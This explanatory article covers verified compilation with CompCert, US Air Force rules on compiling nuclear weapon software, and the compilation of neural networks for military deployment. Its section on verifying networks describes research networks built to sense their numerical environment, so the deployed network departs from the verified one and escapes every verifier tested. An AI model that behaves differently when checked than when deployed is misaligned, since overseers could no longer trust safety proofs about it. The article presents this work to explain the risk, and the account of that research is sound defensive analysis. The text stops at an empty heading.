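# Verified compilers for weapon code and the compilation of neural networks for deployment

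## How a program or a trained network becomes running code

A compiler translates source code, the text a programmer writes, into instructions that a processor can execute. Programmers review, analyse and prove properties of the source code, but the processor runs the compiler's output, so a fault introduced during translation is in code that few people ever read. Builders of high-consequence systems, such as nuclear weapon controllers, therefore require separate evidence that the translation is correct. Some use a verified compiler, which comes with a machine-checked proof that its output preserves the meaning of the source for every program it accepts. Others use an ordinary compiler and check its output.

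Neural networks raise the same problem. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights, which a training procedure sets from example data. Developers usually train and evaluate a network on large machines, then run a reworked version on a server, a phone or a vehicle's computer. A chain of programs translates the first version into the second, and most of these programs have no proof that the network behaves the same afterwards.

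### Three toolchains

The toolchain is the set of programs that turn what a developer writes or trains into code that a machine can execute. For a program in C, it begins with a preprocessor, which pastes in shared definitions. The compiler proper then rearranges and removes operations to make the program faster or smaller, and produces assembly language, a readable notation for the processor's instructions. An assembler converts that notation into numeric object files. Finally, a linker joins the object files to library routines, assigns everything a place in memory, and writes the binary that the processor runs. People often call this whole chain "the compiler", which obscures the fact that errors can occur at any stage. *Formal Methods* (Morris Wright, Armstrong and colleagues, 2023), an account of weapon software assurance at Sandia National Laboratories, lists verification of the separate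 stages as unfinished research.

Some functions run directly in circuitry, with no stored sequence of instructions. An engineer describes the logic in a hardware description language, and a synthesis program turns the description into a netlist, a list of logic gates and their connections. Other tools then turn the netlist into either a programming file that configures a general-purpose logic chip or fabrication data for a chip that permanently does one job. The US Air Force counts all of this as software. The Department of the Air Force's *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (2020) generally apply to "any technology involving automatic translation from a design language to an operational format", and extend to configuration and data files that affect what a weapon system does.

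A trained network starts out as a set of weights and a computation graph, which describes the network's mathematical operations and the data that flow between them. Developers commonly export the graph to an exchange format such as ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange), which tools from different vendors can read. Quantization then replaces the high-precision weights with lower-precision ones to save memory, time or power. A graph compiler merges some operations, drops others, and generates or selects kernels, the routines that carry out the operations on a particular chip. Finally, a runtime loads the compiled network and launches the kernels.

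| | Program in C | Logic device | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting form | Source code | Hardware description | Trained weights and computation graph |
| Forms in between | Assembly language, object files | Netlist | Exchange file, quantized graph |
| What the machine takes | Binary | Programming file or finished chip | Kernels and a runtime |
| What fixes the meaning of the starting form | Language standard | Language standard | Mathematics over the real numbers |

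The network column simplifies what happens in practice. *Deep learning acceleration at the resource-constrained tactical edge*, by Geerhart, Wang and colleagues, describes a US Army Research Laboratory framework that works directly on models from PyTorch, a widely used training library. The framework identifies which of a model's modules can be handled by TensorRT, a graph compiler and runtime from the chip maker NVIDIA. It replaces those modules with faster TensorRT versions and rebuilds the model around them, so the final model runs on two execution systems.

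One trained network can also become several deployed networks. According to *NVIDIA Jetson Orin Nano*, a technical guide to a small embedded computer, a compiled TensorRT network will not run on a different GPU architecture, or even on the same board under a different TensorRT version, so developers must build it on the target hardware. A fleet with two kinds of board needs two builds, and evidence about one does not automatically apply to the other.

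### What a correct translation preserves

Semantic preservation means that translated code does only what the source's defined meaning permits. A miscompilation is a translation that violates this property. Both definitions depend on the language standard, and the C standard leaves much open. For example, it does not specify the order of evaluation for a function call's arguments, so two correct compilers can translate the same source into programs that behave differently.

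The standard also contains a more dangerous kind of freedom. Undefined behaviour is an operation to which the standard gives no meaning at all, so that a compiler may treat it in any way. Reading past the end of an array is one case. Reading through a null pointer, a pointer that points at nothing, is another, and it can cost a program a safety check:

```c
int read_state(struct device *d)
{
    int s = d->state;   /* reads through the pointer d */
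    if (d == NULL)      /* safety check: is d null? */
        return -1;
    return s;
}
```

The programmer wanted the function to return an error code when `d` is null, but wrote the read one line too early. If `d` is null, the read is undefined, and the standard places no requirement on what the program does. If `d` is not null, the check is false and has no effect. An optimizing compiler may therefore delete the check.

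GCC, the compiler that Linux developers were using, removed a null-pointer check from a Linux driver for virtual network interfaces because the function read a field through the pointer three lines before testing it. INCIBE's *CVE-2009-1897* (2009), an entry in a public catalogue of security flaws, records that a local user could gain privileges in kernel versions 2.6.30 and 2.6.30.1 if whoever built the kernel had left out the GCC option that keeps such checks. A read through a null pointer usually crashes a program because there is usually no memory at address zero. If an attacker can place memory there, the read succeeds and execution continues without the check. Kernel developers repaired the driver and adopted the GCC option.

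The fault lay in the source code, and GCC kept to the C standard, so this was not a miscompilation by the definition above. A proof that the compiler preserves semantics would not have exposed the fault, since such a proof covers only programs whose behaviour the standard defines. Anyone who relies on a verified compiler needs separate evidence that the source code is free of undefined behaviour.

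### Proving, checking and testing

Engineers can gain confidence in a translation by proving the translator correct, by checking each translation it makes, or by testing the output.

Proving the translator correct takes a lot of work, but the proof covers every later program that the translator accepts. A new optimization in the translator needs a new proof. The proof also depends on a trusted computing base, which is everything the proof does not cover but that must be correct for its conclusion to hold. Sandia uses the verified C compiler CompCert, and Morris Wright and colleagues point out that the linker, the preprocessor and the standard C library have no corresponding guarantee.

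Translation validation does not require trusting the compiler. A separate tool takes the input and output of one compiler run and tries to prove that they match. A compiler bug then matters only if it affects this build, and the check should fail if it does. The check must be repeated for every build, and it can fail to find a proof for a correct translation, leaving an engineer to work out what happened. Chip designers use a form of this called logic equivalence checking, which proves that two circuit descriptions give the same outputs for all inputs and states.

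Testing runs the real binary on the real processor and needs no access to the compiler's internals, but it lacks coverage. A function of two 32-bit numbers has 2^64 possible inputs, about 1.8 × 10^19, and trying them all at a billion tests a second would take about 585 years. Nuclear weapons have "always/never" requirements, meaning that the weapon must always work when properly authorized and never otherwise. Morris Wright and colleagues hold that no amount of testing can guarantee that these requirements are met, and that engineers have to reason about them mathematically.

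In its manual, the Department of the Air Force accepts analysis and inspection as generally appropriate for showing compliance, but rates methods that execute the software as more likely to detect anomalous behaviour, particularly in complex systems. This preference for testing is compatible with the use of proofs. A proof covers every input but applies to a mathematical model of the program and the machine, while a test exercises the real system on very few inputs. The gap between the model and the real system is unusually wide for neural networks.

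### The network on paper and the network on the chip

Researchers have built verifiers that prove properties of trained networks. Often the property is robustness, which means that every input within a small distance of a given input, such as a slightly altered copy of an image, receives the same label. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) ask which network such a proof applies to.

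They write the trained network as a function f(x; θ), where x is the input and θ stands for the weights, all of them real numbers of unlimited precision. They add a final step that subtracts the score of each rival label from the score of the correct one. Robustness over a set D of nearby inputs then becomes a single condition:

for every x in D, f(x; θ) ≥ 0.

No ordinary chip computes f. A chip computes what Szász and colleagues write as r(x; θ, E), where E is the deployment environment: the number format, the hardware, the software optimizations and the order of operations. Parallel hardware can change that order from one run to the next, so r yields a set of possible outputs. The condition that matters to a user is therefore a different one:

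for every x in D that the machine can represent, and every z in r(x; θ, E), z ≥ 0.

A verifier is sound if everything it declares true is true. Szász and colleagues prove that soundness for the condition on f does not imply soundness for the condition on r. Their proof covers interval analysis, the widely used method that pushes a lower and an upper bound through the network. The chip may not be able to represent the weights exactly, and it rounds intermediate results. A margin just above zero in exact arithmetic can therefore come out below zero on the chip. A slightly negative margin can also round to zero, in which case the deployed network passes where the theoretical one fails.

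Running the verifier at higher precision gives a better answer about f but does not change r, unless the deployment also uses the higher precision. For a network trained in good faith, it is reasonable to assume that rounding errors are tiny compared with most margins, but this assumption fails against an adversary. Szász and colleagues constructed networks that detect features of their environment, such as numerical precision, and change their behaviour in response, so that the deployed network can differ from the theoretical one by any amount. All the verifiers they tested missed this. The attacker needs control over the weights and enough knowledge of the target environment, both of which a supplier of models for a known device could have.

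Searching for bad inputs on the deployed implementation tests what will actually run, but failing to find any does not prove that none exist. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic, in which designers can bound the rounding error, as a way to get proofs that hold in deployment.

An analysis of the trained model applies to the deployed network only if every step in between preserves the property that the analysis established. Exact preservation is usually impossible because quantization deliberately changes the function. Developers have to choose what to preserve: outputs within a stated tolerance, the same label on every input in some region, or only the same accuracy on a test set. Equal accuracy is a weak requirement, since two classifiers that are each right on 95% of a test set can still disagree on as much as 10% of it.

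### Compiled networks in military use

The US Navy uses this kind of toolchain for its underwater drones. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit brings commercial technology into the armed forces, and its catalog entry *Latent AI — AMMO* describes a product that can "optimize, quantize, and compile" machine learning models for edge hardware (small computers carried in the field). The targets include ordinary processors, graphics chips and signal processors. AMMO is a Navy project on automatic target recognition, and ExecutiveBiz reports that the Defense Innovation Unit moved tools from five vendors, including Latent AI, into production for unmanned underwater vehicles. The early work was on mine countermeasures, according to Axios' *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push* (2025). The algorithms pick out shapes in sonar data, and an official of the unit told gCaptain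 that the effort had helped halve the time it takes to search the ocean floor for mines.

According to the catalog entry, compression will cause "minimal accuracy loss", which is the weak kind of preservation. The entry also describes rapid retraining and redeployment as a main purpose of the project. Every retrained model must be quantized and compiled again, so any evidence about the previous build goes out of date.

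The public record is thinner for nuclear weapons. The Air Force manual on nuclear weapon software does not mention neural networks or machine learning. Morris Wright and colleagues describe state machines, C code and processor designs in weapon components, but they mention machine learning only as a possible aid to optimizing certified compilers. The Air Force is rewriting its manual, partly to keep up with emerging technology, but Segura's account of the rewrite, *DAF Weapons Safety Division Re-writes Nuclear Safety Design Criteria*, does not mention AI.

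There is more evidence of AI being used around nuclear weapons than inside them. According to a nominee's written answers, reported by The Washington Times (2025), the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains US warheads, uses AI for material discovery, design optimization and manufacturing. None of those uses puts a network inside a weapon. On command and control, Paul Scharre and Michael Depp judge in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (War on the Rocks) that AI in nuclear operations is "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, with some work under way in cybersecurity. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* gives a more alarming account, arguing from contracting records and commanders' statements that AI is entering the systems that predict launches. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, describes existing early-warning systems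 as semi-automated and treats the integration of AI as an unsettled question. All three articles cover warning, planning and command, not the code that arms or releases a weapon.

These sources do not show a compiled neural network in a nuclear weapon function, but they cannot rule one out because weapon designs are secret. If a program office proposed one, the Air Force's definition of software looks broad enough to cover it. The weights would count as a data file that affects the weapon system's actions, and quantization and graph compilation would count as automatic translation into an operational format.

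## The US Air Force rules for translating nuclear weapon software

The Department of the Air Force sets its design criteria for nuclear weapon software in the manual DAFMAN 91-119. The current edition dates from March 2020 and incorporates changes from August 2022. The manual applies to software that handles data used to target, prearm, arm, launch, release or authorize a nuclear weapon, to monitor its use, or to make it safe. It also covers test software that checks the connection between a delivery platform and its warhead.

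Clauses with "shall" are mandatory, and clauses with "should" are guidance. A code after each mandatory clause marks the level of authority that can waive it. Many mandatory clauses come with a "should" sentence describing evidence of compliance, so a program must reach the result but has some choice in how to demonstrate it. For translation, the Air Force makes several of the surrounding conditions mandatory, but the central check, recompiling the software and comparing the result, is only guidance.

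The manual covers any automatic translation, including translation into source code. For example, some developers draw a program as a model and have a tool generate the C code. The generated code must meet the same requirements as handwritten code, and it should be intelligible and easy to audit. Reviewers may consult the model but should not rely on it alone. The Air Force therefore wants people to judge a program by its source code, so other rules must control the steps from source code to binary.

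### Buying a compiler

The Department of the Air Force does not require certification for compilers. It advises that tools should be mature, come from a reputable source and suit the task. The Air Force Safety Center, which certifies weapon software, may rule out a tool or vendor based on threat data. The department does not define "mature" for tools, but it does for real-time operating systems, which schedule a weapon computer's tasks to meet deadlines. These systems must have been on the market for at least five years and have averaged fewer than two updates a year to the core of the scheduler.

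Developers must obtain compilers and other tools that turn source code into machine code in a way that prevents anyone from deliberately inserting malicious code into a weapon system. The evidence should show a "blind buy" or another arrangement that keeps the toolmaker and any malicious party from recognizing what the tool is for. The independent verifiers do not have to check this if the developer has put the tools under a supply chain risk management plan.

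A blind buy seems intended to keep an attacker from learning which copy of a compiler will build weapon code and tampering with that copy alone. Without that knowledge, the attacker would have to tamper with every customer's copy, and other customers might notice. The Department of Energy, which is responsible for the warheads, has a similar concern. Its *Security and Use Control of Nuclear Explosives and Nuclear Weapons* (2024) lists protection of the supply chain against components with malicious content, and cybersecurity in "sourcing and coding".

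A blind buy does not protect against ordinary bugs, since the weapon developer receives the same ones as everyone else. The Air Force reduces that risk indirectly, through rules on source code. Developers must follow an industry coding guideline, such as the Motor Industry Software Reliability Association's for C and C++, and must initialize all variables. Reading an uninitialized variable is usually undefined behaviour in C, so the initialization rule removes one source of it.

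Under the rules, developers should use the standard library functions that come with the compiler rather than write their own, so library code ends up in the weapon's binary. Another clause bars commercial and open-source software unless its source code is available and the developer has fully reviewed it. Together, the two clauses appear to require developers to review the library's source code, even though the compiler's own source code needs no review.

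### Two kinds of independent review

When the Safety Center requires it, a team independent of the developer reviews the software. The Department of the Air Force defines two such reviews. The Nuclear Safety Analysis and Technical Evaluation (NSATE) determines whether the software meets the safety requirements. The Nuclear Safety Cross-Check Analysis (NSCCA) does the same and also determines whether the software can do anything else that might violate nuclear safety.

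Reviewers in an NSATE assume that any defect is an accident, while reviewers in an NSCCA also look for sabotage. NSCCA reviewers must write the procedures for this search themselves and protect their own work from sabotage. They must report any defect that looks deliberate directly to the Safety Center.

The choice of review depends on how close a component is to a "Critical Signal", the Air Force's term for an action or message that helps ready a weapon for use or return it to a safe state. Software that starts, alters or validates a Critical Signal should receive an NSCCA, as should any software that shares unpartitioned memory with it. The guideline is an NSATE for software less directly involved, such as a component that passes targeting data within an aircraft, or test equipment that checks critical parts before installation.

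Both reviews have strict rules on independence. The reviewers and the developer must not belong to the same company or government organization. The developer may not take on a former reviewer for three years or one software release cycle, whichever is longer. Reviewers sign nondisclosure agreements and may not share their methods with the developer. Their defect reports should not reveal which procedure found the defect. A developer who knew the tests could write code that passed them but misbehaved in cases they didn't cover.

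### Recompiling and comparing

Either review should end with what the Department of the Air Force calls a bit-for-bit comparison. The reviewers use a toolchain they have assembled themselves to recompile the source code they have examined. They disassemble the resulting object file if necessary and compare its contents with the object file that the developer delivered.

The reviewers must assemble the toolchain independently. The developer should give them only the tools and data they need to duplicate its environment, and they should get everything else from the original provider, such as the tool company. The comparison is recommended but not required. A separate mandatory clause allows only certified configurations into operational use, and gives bit-for-bit comparison as one possible way to show that the fielded software is the certified software.

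The comparison works only if the build is reproducible, meaning that the same source code and toolchain always produce the same binary. Many ordinary builds are not reproducible; for example, a compiler may write the date or a folder name into its output, so that two binaries differ even though their instructions are the same. Disassembly, which turns machine code back into readable assembly language, helps reviewers tell these harmless differences from changes in the program.

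A match shows that two parties obtained the same output, but not that the output is correct. The Air Force states that the reviewers and the developer should use the same toolchain, so a compiler bug will affect both builds in the same way.

| What went wrong | Result of the comparison | Other checks that might reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The developer built the binary from different source code | Mismatch | Testing |
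| Someone altered the developer's copy of the compiler | Mismatch, if the reviewers' copy is clean | Testing, reading the disassembly |
| The program triggers a bug in the compiler | Match | Testing, reading the disassembly |
| The vendor sent every customer the same compromised compiler | Match | Reading the disassembly, building with an unrelated compiler |
| The source code is wrong | Match | Source review, testing |

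If two teams had built the Linux driver described earlier with the same version of GCC and the same settings, GCC would have deleted the null-pointer check from both builds. The instructions would have matched, so the comparison would not have revealed the deletion.

The rules use a single toolchain because two different compilers almost never produce identical instructions, so a bit-for-bit comparison between them would fail on nearly every correct build. Reviewers would then have to show that two different binaries behave alike, which is much harder. When developers copy critical software to a write-once disc, which involves no translation, the Air Force instead requires them to compare the disc with the original using a different program from the one that wrote it. Otherwise, one faulty program could make an error and then fail to detect it.

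A compromised compiler could insert malicious code into each new version of itself without leaving a trace in any source code. The usual defense is to rebuild the compiler with an independent toolchain and compare the results. The Air Force's reviewers have an independently acquired copy of the same toolchain, which is a weaker safeguard because it can expose tampering with one copy but not a compromise that reached all of them. The blind-buy rule reduces that risk somewhat by making a targeted attack harder.

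The Air Force guidance mentions disassembly only as an aid to comparing two files. A reviewer could also read the assembly language against the source code to find a missing check or a wrong constant, whatever the cause. This work is slow, because an optimizing compiler merges, reorders and deletes operations until few lines of source code have a clear counterpart in the output.

Testing is the mandatory check most likely to expose a miscompilation. The reviewers must carry out the final NSATE or NSCCA with data that represent real operations, either on hardware equivalent to the production system, running the production software, or on a demonstrably equivalent emulation or simulation. These tests would probably expose a miscompilation that affects ordinary inputs, but they might miss one that needs a rare combination of inputs. This limitation matters because the second half of an NSCCA,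 which concerns whether the software does anything unauthorized, covers all inputs. An emulator may also conceal a fault by handling an instruction differently from the real processor.

The Air Force is stricter about circuitry than about compiled C. For programmable logic and custom chips, reviewers must verify that the output of the translation matches the hardware description. The rules do not require an equivalent check for C.

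### The ban on just-in-time compilation

Just-in-time compilation translates parts of a program into machine code while the program runs. Web browsers do this with JavaScript. The compiler can track which parts run most often and optimize those, so the machine code may depend on what the program has done so far.

The Department of the Air Force rules this out "due to the variability of the executable from one execution to the next". That statement introduces the manual's guidance on programming languages, and the binding clause requires software to use the same static memory map, with code and data at fixed addresses, every time it runs or restarts. To show compliance, verifiers should establish that the software contains no just-in-time compilation. For the same reason, the Air Force discourages dynamic linking, in which a program loads library code when it starts, especially if the code's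 address can change each time. It recommends only Ada, C and C++ for new software.

The Air Force objects to just-in-time compilation because reviewers recompile, compare and test one particular binary, and the machine code that will run in the field does not yet exist when they do this. The objection applies even to a correct just-in-time compiler, which can produce different but equivalent code on each run.

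Other mandatory clauses would hinder just-in-time compilation even without the ban. Software must not be able to modify its own instructions or those of another application. Memory that holds instructions must be read-only, and memory that holds variables must not be executable, so a program cannot write new instructions and then run them. Developers may use other mechanisms if they prove them effective. The weapon system must load and verify all its instructions before executing any of them, and must revert to a safe state if it detects an unauthorized change to its code while running. These clauses are meant to ensure that the reviewers' evidence about the certified binary also applies to the code that executes.

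### When the toolchain changes

A program's toolchain can change while its source code stays the same, for instance when a vendor stops supporting an old compiler. Under Department of the Air Force guidance, a component that would normally need an NSATE or an NSCCA should receive one after it is rebuilt with a changed toolchain or moved to a different processor, and the reviewers should concentrate on the effects of that change. The manual does not define a changed toolchain, so on a literal reading even a minor compiler update would count.

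The guideline is lighter when nuclear critical software, the software that can affect Critical Signals, has to be rebuilt only because something else in the same build has changed. The developer performs regression testing, which means repeating existing tests to check that a change has broken nothing, and should provide evidence that the nuclear critical software is identical to the certified version. The Air Force suggests comparing intermediate build steps. This makes sense because the linker may move unchanged code to new addresses when the code around it grows or shrinks. The final binaries then differ, but the object files from before linking can still match.

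Bit-for-bit comparison is most useful in this situation because the earlier object code has already been reviewed and tested, so a match carries that evidence over to the new build. A first certification has no earlier evidence, so a match establishes only where the binary came from. Even in a rebuild, the match does not cover the linker's new arrangement. When the Safety Center requires regression testing, the developer must run the final round on production-equivalent hardware, and the clause does not list emulation as an alternative.

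The National Security Agency and the Department of Energy qualify some software for use in equipment they provide. This software needs no Air Force design certification as long as its operating and development environments are identical to those in which the agency qualified it. The Air Force counts compilers as part of the development environment, along with processor architectures, clock rates and operating systems, so recompiling the same source code with a different compiler would end the exemption.

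These rules make frequent rebuilding laborious. Many software companies reduce that work through continuous delivery, in which automated tests run on each new version and the version goes into service if it passes. A mandatory attachment added in 2022 forbids this for nuclear critical software, on the ground that it would bypass the independent reviewers. Program offices may use continuous delivery for other software in a weapon system if they isolate the critical part, for example by allowing data to flow out of the critical software but never into it.

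### The 2025 rewrite

More than 80 weapons safety experts from the Air Force, other government bodies and industry spent three days rewriting the manual, as Segura reported in *DAF Weapons Safety Division rewrites nuclear safety design criteria*. The Safety Center wanted to improve the safety criteria while giving acquisition programs more flexibility. A photograph issued with the article shows the session on June 4, 2025, and according to its caption, the rewritten manual was expected to be published later that year.

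In another caption in *DAFMAN 91-119 re-write*, Catanach (2025) describes Loren Teigland, the software surety engineer who led the conference, going over proposed changes to section 4.3.1.2. The current edition has no section with that number, because its section 4.3 is a single paragraph that defines safety requirements. Unless the caption is wrong, the draft had a different structure in the chapter on verification, which also contains the rules on recompiling.

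No new edition has been found, and in July 2026 the Air Force's publications website still carried the 2020 text with the 2022 changes. It is therefore unknown whether the new edition will treat compilers differently or mention machine learning for the first time. Segura's article does not mention compilers.

The software manual takes its four basic safety standards from a 2013 Pentagon directive, which the Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024) cancelled and replaced in December 2024. The standards had not changed in substance since 1960, according to the Department of Defense's *DOD Reissues Nuclear Weapons Systems Surety Program Standards*, and officials revised them to account for digital threats. The Air Force updated its top-level policy to match in January 2026 with the Department of the Air Force's *Nuclear Weapons and Systems Surety* (2026), but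 the software manual still cites the cancelled directive.

A newer Pentagon instruction, described in MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, covers AI-generated code across the whole department. It took effect on September 8, 2026. Developers must treat AI-generated code as unverified input, and a person must review and approve any AI-generated change to a safety-critical function. Developers must also record which models and versions generated or tested the software. The Air Force manual already holds generated source code to the same requirements as any other source code. Neither the instruction nor the manual requires proof that the compiler translates the code correctly.

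## CompCert and its use at Sandia for weapon controllers

Sandia National Laboratories designs the arming, fuzing and firing systems of US nuclear warheads, among other non-nuclear parts. Its engineers need more evidence than the Air Force's bit-for-bit comparison of the developer's and reviewers' builds, which misses compiler bugs because they affect both builds alike. At Sandia, the verified compiler CompCert provides the last in a series of proofs connecting the system's requirements to the binary.

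The controllers suit this approach because they are small. Armstrong says in *Formal Methods in PSAAP IV*, a set of Sandia slides, that most are about as complex as a dishwasher. A typical one has a 5 to 10 megahertz processor and about 100 kilobytes of storage for the programs it boots. But the requirements are numerous and strict.

### From requirements to C code

Morris Wright and colleagues described the chain in 2023. An analyst reads the system's requirements in a Word document and redraws them by hand as a state machine, a set of states with rules for moving between them. The analyst draws it in Stateflow, a commercial tool that can also simulate it. Sandia's own software converts the drawing into QSpec, a specification language with a precise mathematical meaning. A second Word document, which describes the device's software in more detail, goes through the same conversion.

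Two model checkers, NuSMV and Sandia's own MC3, then prove that the detailed state machine agrees with the system-level one. A model checker examines every state a finite model can reach. Next, a Sandia tool turns the detailed state machine into assertions in ACSL, a notation for what a C function requires and guarantees. Frama-C, an analysis tool for C, tries to prove that the code satisfies these assertions. Finally, CompCert compiles the code, and its correctness proof extends the result to the compiled program.

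Each of these proofs establishes refinement. One description refines another if the other permits all of its visible behaviour. The refined description may add detail or settle choices that the more abstract one left open. If a system specification rules out sending an arming signal without authorization, so does every refinement of it. Refinement is also transitive, so if the binary refines the C code and the C code refines the specification, the binary refines the specification.

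This is why "always/never" requirements need an unbroken chain of proof. A "never" requirement covers every possible behaviour, and a single unproved step can allow a forbidden one. Engineers would then learn little about the weapon from even a correct proof about the C code.

Pollard, Armstrong and colleagues (2022), in *Q*, illustrate the software behind the chain, the Q framework, with a coffee machine. The machine waits for a coin, then for the customer to confirm the order, and then brews for two ticks of a clock. An analyst writes the requirements as formulas, such as:

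AG !(state = confirm & brew = 2)

AG means "in every reachable state" and the exclamation mark means "not", so the formula requires that the machine never be waiting for confirmation when the coffee has finished brewing. NuSMV either proves the formula for the model or produces a counterexample, a sequence of steps that violates it. Q turns the counterexample into a test that the designers can replay in Stateflow. *Demonstration of Model-Based Design for Digital Controller Using Formal Methods*, earlier Sandia work by Mayo, Morris Wright and colleagues, included examples that violated their requirements, and verification correctly failed on them.

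Another requirement is that the machine should eventually dispense coffee once it has received a coin. Pollard and colleagues write this as:

coin -> EF (state = ready)

EF means that some possible future leads to the state. The formula is weaker than the English sentence, since a machine that could return to "ready" but never did would satisfy it. The same mistake in a weapon requirement could cause harm and would be hard to catch. People translate the requirements into state machines and formulas by hand, and every later proof depends on that translation being correct.

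The "always" requirements are harder to preserve through refinement than the "never" requirements. Refinement preserves safety properties, which rule out something bad. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, so a program that does nothing could satisfy every "never" requirement and still fail it. Pollard and colleagues can prove liveness for the state machine but not yet for the C code, because that proof needs a fairness assumption, roughly that every component keeps getting its turn. Adding a deadline turns an "always" requirement into a safety property, but engineers must then show that the code runs fast enough.

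Sandia's programmers must write C in a style the tools can handle. Each function may perform at most one externally visible action, such as reading a hardware register. Code that touches hardware sits in separate functions, and the analysts assume rather than prove that these functions behave as described. The controller runs an endless loop that reads messages and calls a handler for each. The handlers contain no loops (Pollard, 2024, *Building Automated Proofs of Refinement Between State Machines and C*), so Q can list every path through a handler and check each against the state machine.

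Q combines parallel state machines into one large machine whose size grows exponentially, and Pollard and colleagues report practical trouble with models that have more than two or three parallel states. The input file for NuSMV can reach many gigabytes. Sandia began developing Q in 2017, and about six people were working on it as of 2024. They had proved some parts of it in Coq, a proof assistant (a program that people use to construct proofs interactively and that checks every step), but still wanted a formal proof of the refinement argument itself.

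The C standard also leaves compilers some choices that Frama-C needs specified, such as the order in which a program evaluates a function's arguments. Pollard and colleagues therefore use a modified CompCert to convert the source code into Clight, a simplified C that CompCert uses internally, and then back into C. The converted code spells out the order of evaluation and the size of each integer. A proof about this code covers only the order that CompCert chose, so it may not apply to a binary from another compiler. Building the final binary with CompCert avoids this problem if both copies of CompCert make the same choices.

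Morris Wright and colleagues describe a second route, which depends less on separate tools interpreting C in the same way. Analysts write a detailed functional specification in Coq, express the requirements as properties of it, and prove those properties. They then prove that the C code matches the specification using the Verified Software Toolchain, a logic for reasoning about C programs inside Coq. Its rules are proved sound for CompCert's own definition of C, so the proofs about the source code and the compiler fit together exactly. The drawback is the labour of manual proofs, which Pollard and colleagues decided against for Q because they take too long and are sensitive to changes in the code.

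### CompCert's theorem

CompCert accepts almost all of standard C and generates code for ARM, PowerPC, x86 and RISC-V processors. Its developers wrote and proved it in Coq, now called Rocq. Leroy, Blazy and colleagues (2016) report in *CompCert* that the proof ran to 100,000 lines and took six person-years.

The theorem concerns a program's observable behaviour: its input and output, and whether and how it ends. Input and output include reads and writes of variables marked "volatile", which C programs use to communicate with hardware. Let B(P) stand for the set of observable behaviours that a program P can have. The theorem in the CompCert manual then amounts to this:

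If CompCert compiles a source program without reporting an error, then every observable behavior of the compiled program either matches or improves on some observable behavior of the source program.

The compiled program may have fewer behaviours than the source. If an expression calls two functions that each print a letter, the C standard allows either order, and CompCert picks one. "Improves on" means that where the source does something undefined, the compiled program may do something more definite. Leroy and colleagues give the example of a program that writes to the third element of a two-element array. The theorem permits the compiled program to overwrite unused memory and finish normally, or to overwrite the function's return address and continue at the wrong place, with unpredictable effects. It also permits CompCert to delete the write because nothing reads the array.

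Engineers who have proved something about a source program S want to know that it also holds for the compiled program C. It does if S has no undefined behaviour and the proof shows that every behaviour of S lies in some set Σ of acceptable behaviours. By the theorem, any behaviour b of C either equals some behaviour b′ of S or improves on it. Because b′ contains nothing undefined to improve, b = b′, so b also lies in Σ. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) includes the condition in the theorem: if compilation succeeds and the source program runs without undefined behaviour, the assembly code has the same observable behaviour.

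The Linux driver described earlier fails this condition, and Sandia's chain needs separate evidence that its own C code meets it.

The theorem applies only when the compiler succeeds, so a compiler that rejected every program would satisfy it. Only experience with CompCert can therefore show whether it is useful. Observable behaviour also excludes execution time and memory use, so a compiled controller could miss a deadline or run out of stack (the memory that holds each active function's data) without contradicting the theorem.

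### Proving a compiler correct

Blazy (2023), in *Verified compilation*, introduces the method with a compiler small enough to verify in a few lines. Its source language consists of numbers, variables and additions. Its target is a stack machine, which keeps numbers in a pile and works only at the top. The machine has three instructions: push a number, load a variable's value onto the stack, and add, which removes the top two numbers and pushes their sum. The compiler has one rule for each kind of expression:

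```
compile(n)       =  push n
compile(x)       =  load x
compile(a1 + a2) =  compile(a1); compile(a2); add
```

For the expression x + 3, the compiler produces "load x; push 3; add". If x is 4, the stack holds 4 after the first instruction, 4 and 3 after the second, and 7 at the end.

The claim is that, for every expression a and any initial stack, running the code for a adds the value of a to the top of the stack and leaves the rest unchanged. The proof is by induction on the structure of a.

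1. If a is a number n, the code is "push n", which adds n to the stack.
2. If a is a variable x, the code is "load x", which adds the value of x.
3. If a is a1 + a2, assume that the claim holds for the two smaller expressions, with values v1 and v2. The code for a1 adds v1. The code for a2 then starts from a stack with v1 on top, and adds v2. The add instruction removes both and pushes v1 + v2, which is the value of a.

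Every expression consists of finitely many numbers, variables and additions, so the three cases cover them all. The claim must hold "whatever is on the stack beforehand" because a claim about an empty stack alone would fail in the third case, where v1 is already on the stack when the code for a2 starts. Checking the proof also exposes mistakes. For example, if the language had subtraction and the machine subtracted its two numbers in the wrong order, the third case would end with v2 − v1 instead of v1 − v2, and Coq would reject the proof.

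This argument works for expressions because evaluating them always ends. A controller's main loop should never end, so CompCert's developers use a simulation proof, which compares the source and compiled programs step by step. They define when a state of the compiled program matches a state of the source program, and prove that the two starting states match. They then prove that whenever the source program takes a step, the compiled program can take one or more steps with the same input and output and reach a matching state. In Blazy's example, the single source step x := x + 1 becomes four machine instructions, which load x, push 1, add, and store the result in x.

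Optimization complicates the method because the compiler may delete a step, so that the source program takes a step while the compiled program takes none. This is acceptable as long as it does not continue forever. Otherwise, a compiler could turn an endless loop into a program that stops at once, and every step would still seem to match. To rule this out, the developers assign a whole number to each source state and prove that it decreases whenever the source program takes a step and the compiled program does not. A whole number cannot decrease forever, so the compiled program must eventually take a step.

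A proof that follows the source program's steps shows that the compiled program can do whatever the source does, but safety requires that it can do nothing else. If the compiled program is deterministic, meaning that it has only one behaviour, the first fact implies the second, because that one behaviour must be the source's. This argument fails where the compiler chooses between permitted orders of evaluation, because the source then has behaviours that the compiled program lacks. For that choice, the proof has to start from the compiled program's steps and find source steps that correspond to them.

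The verified part of CompCert has 15 passes, which take a program from C to assembly through eight intermediate languages. The developers proved each pass separately and then combined the results, since a chain of simulations is itself a simulation. Pollard and colleagues also use simulation for the earlier step in Sandia's process, from the state machine to the C code. They use a weak simulation, which allows the C code extra internal steps, and borrow CompCert's notion of an observable event.

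### Random testing

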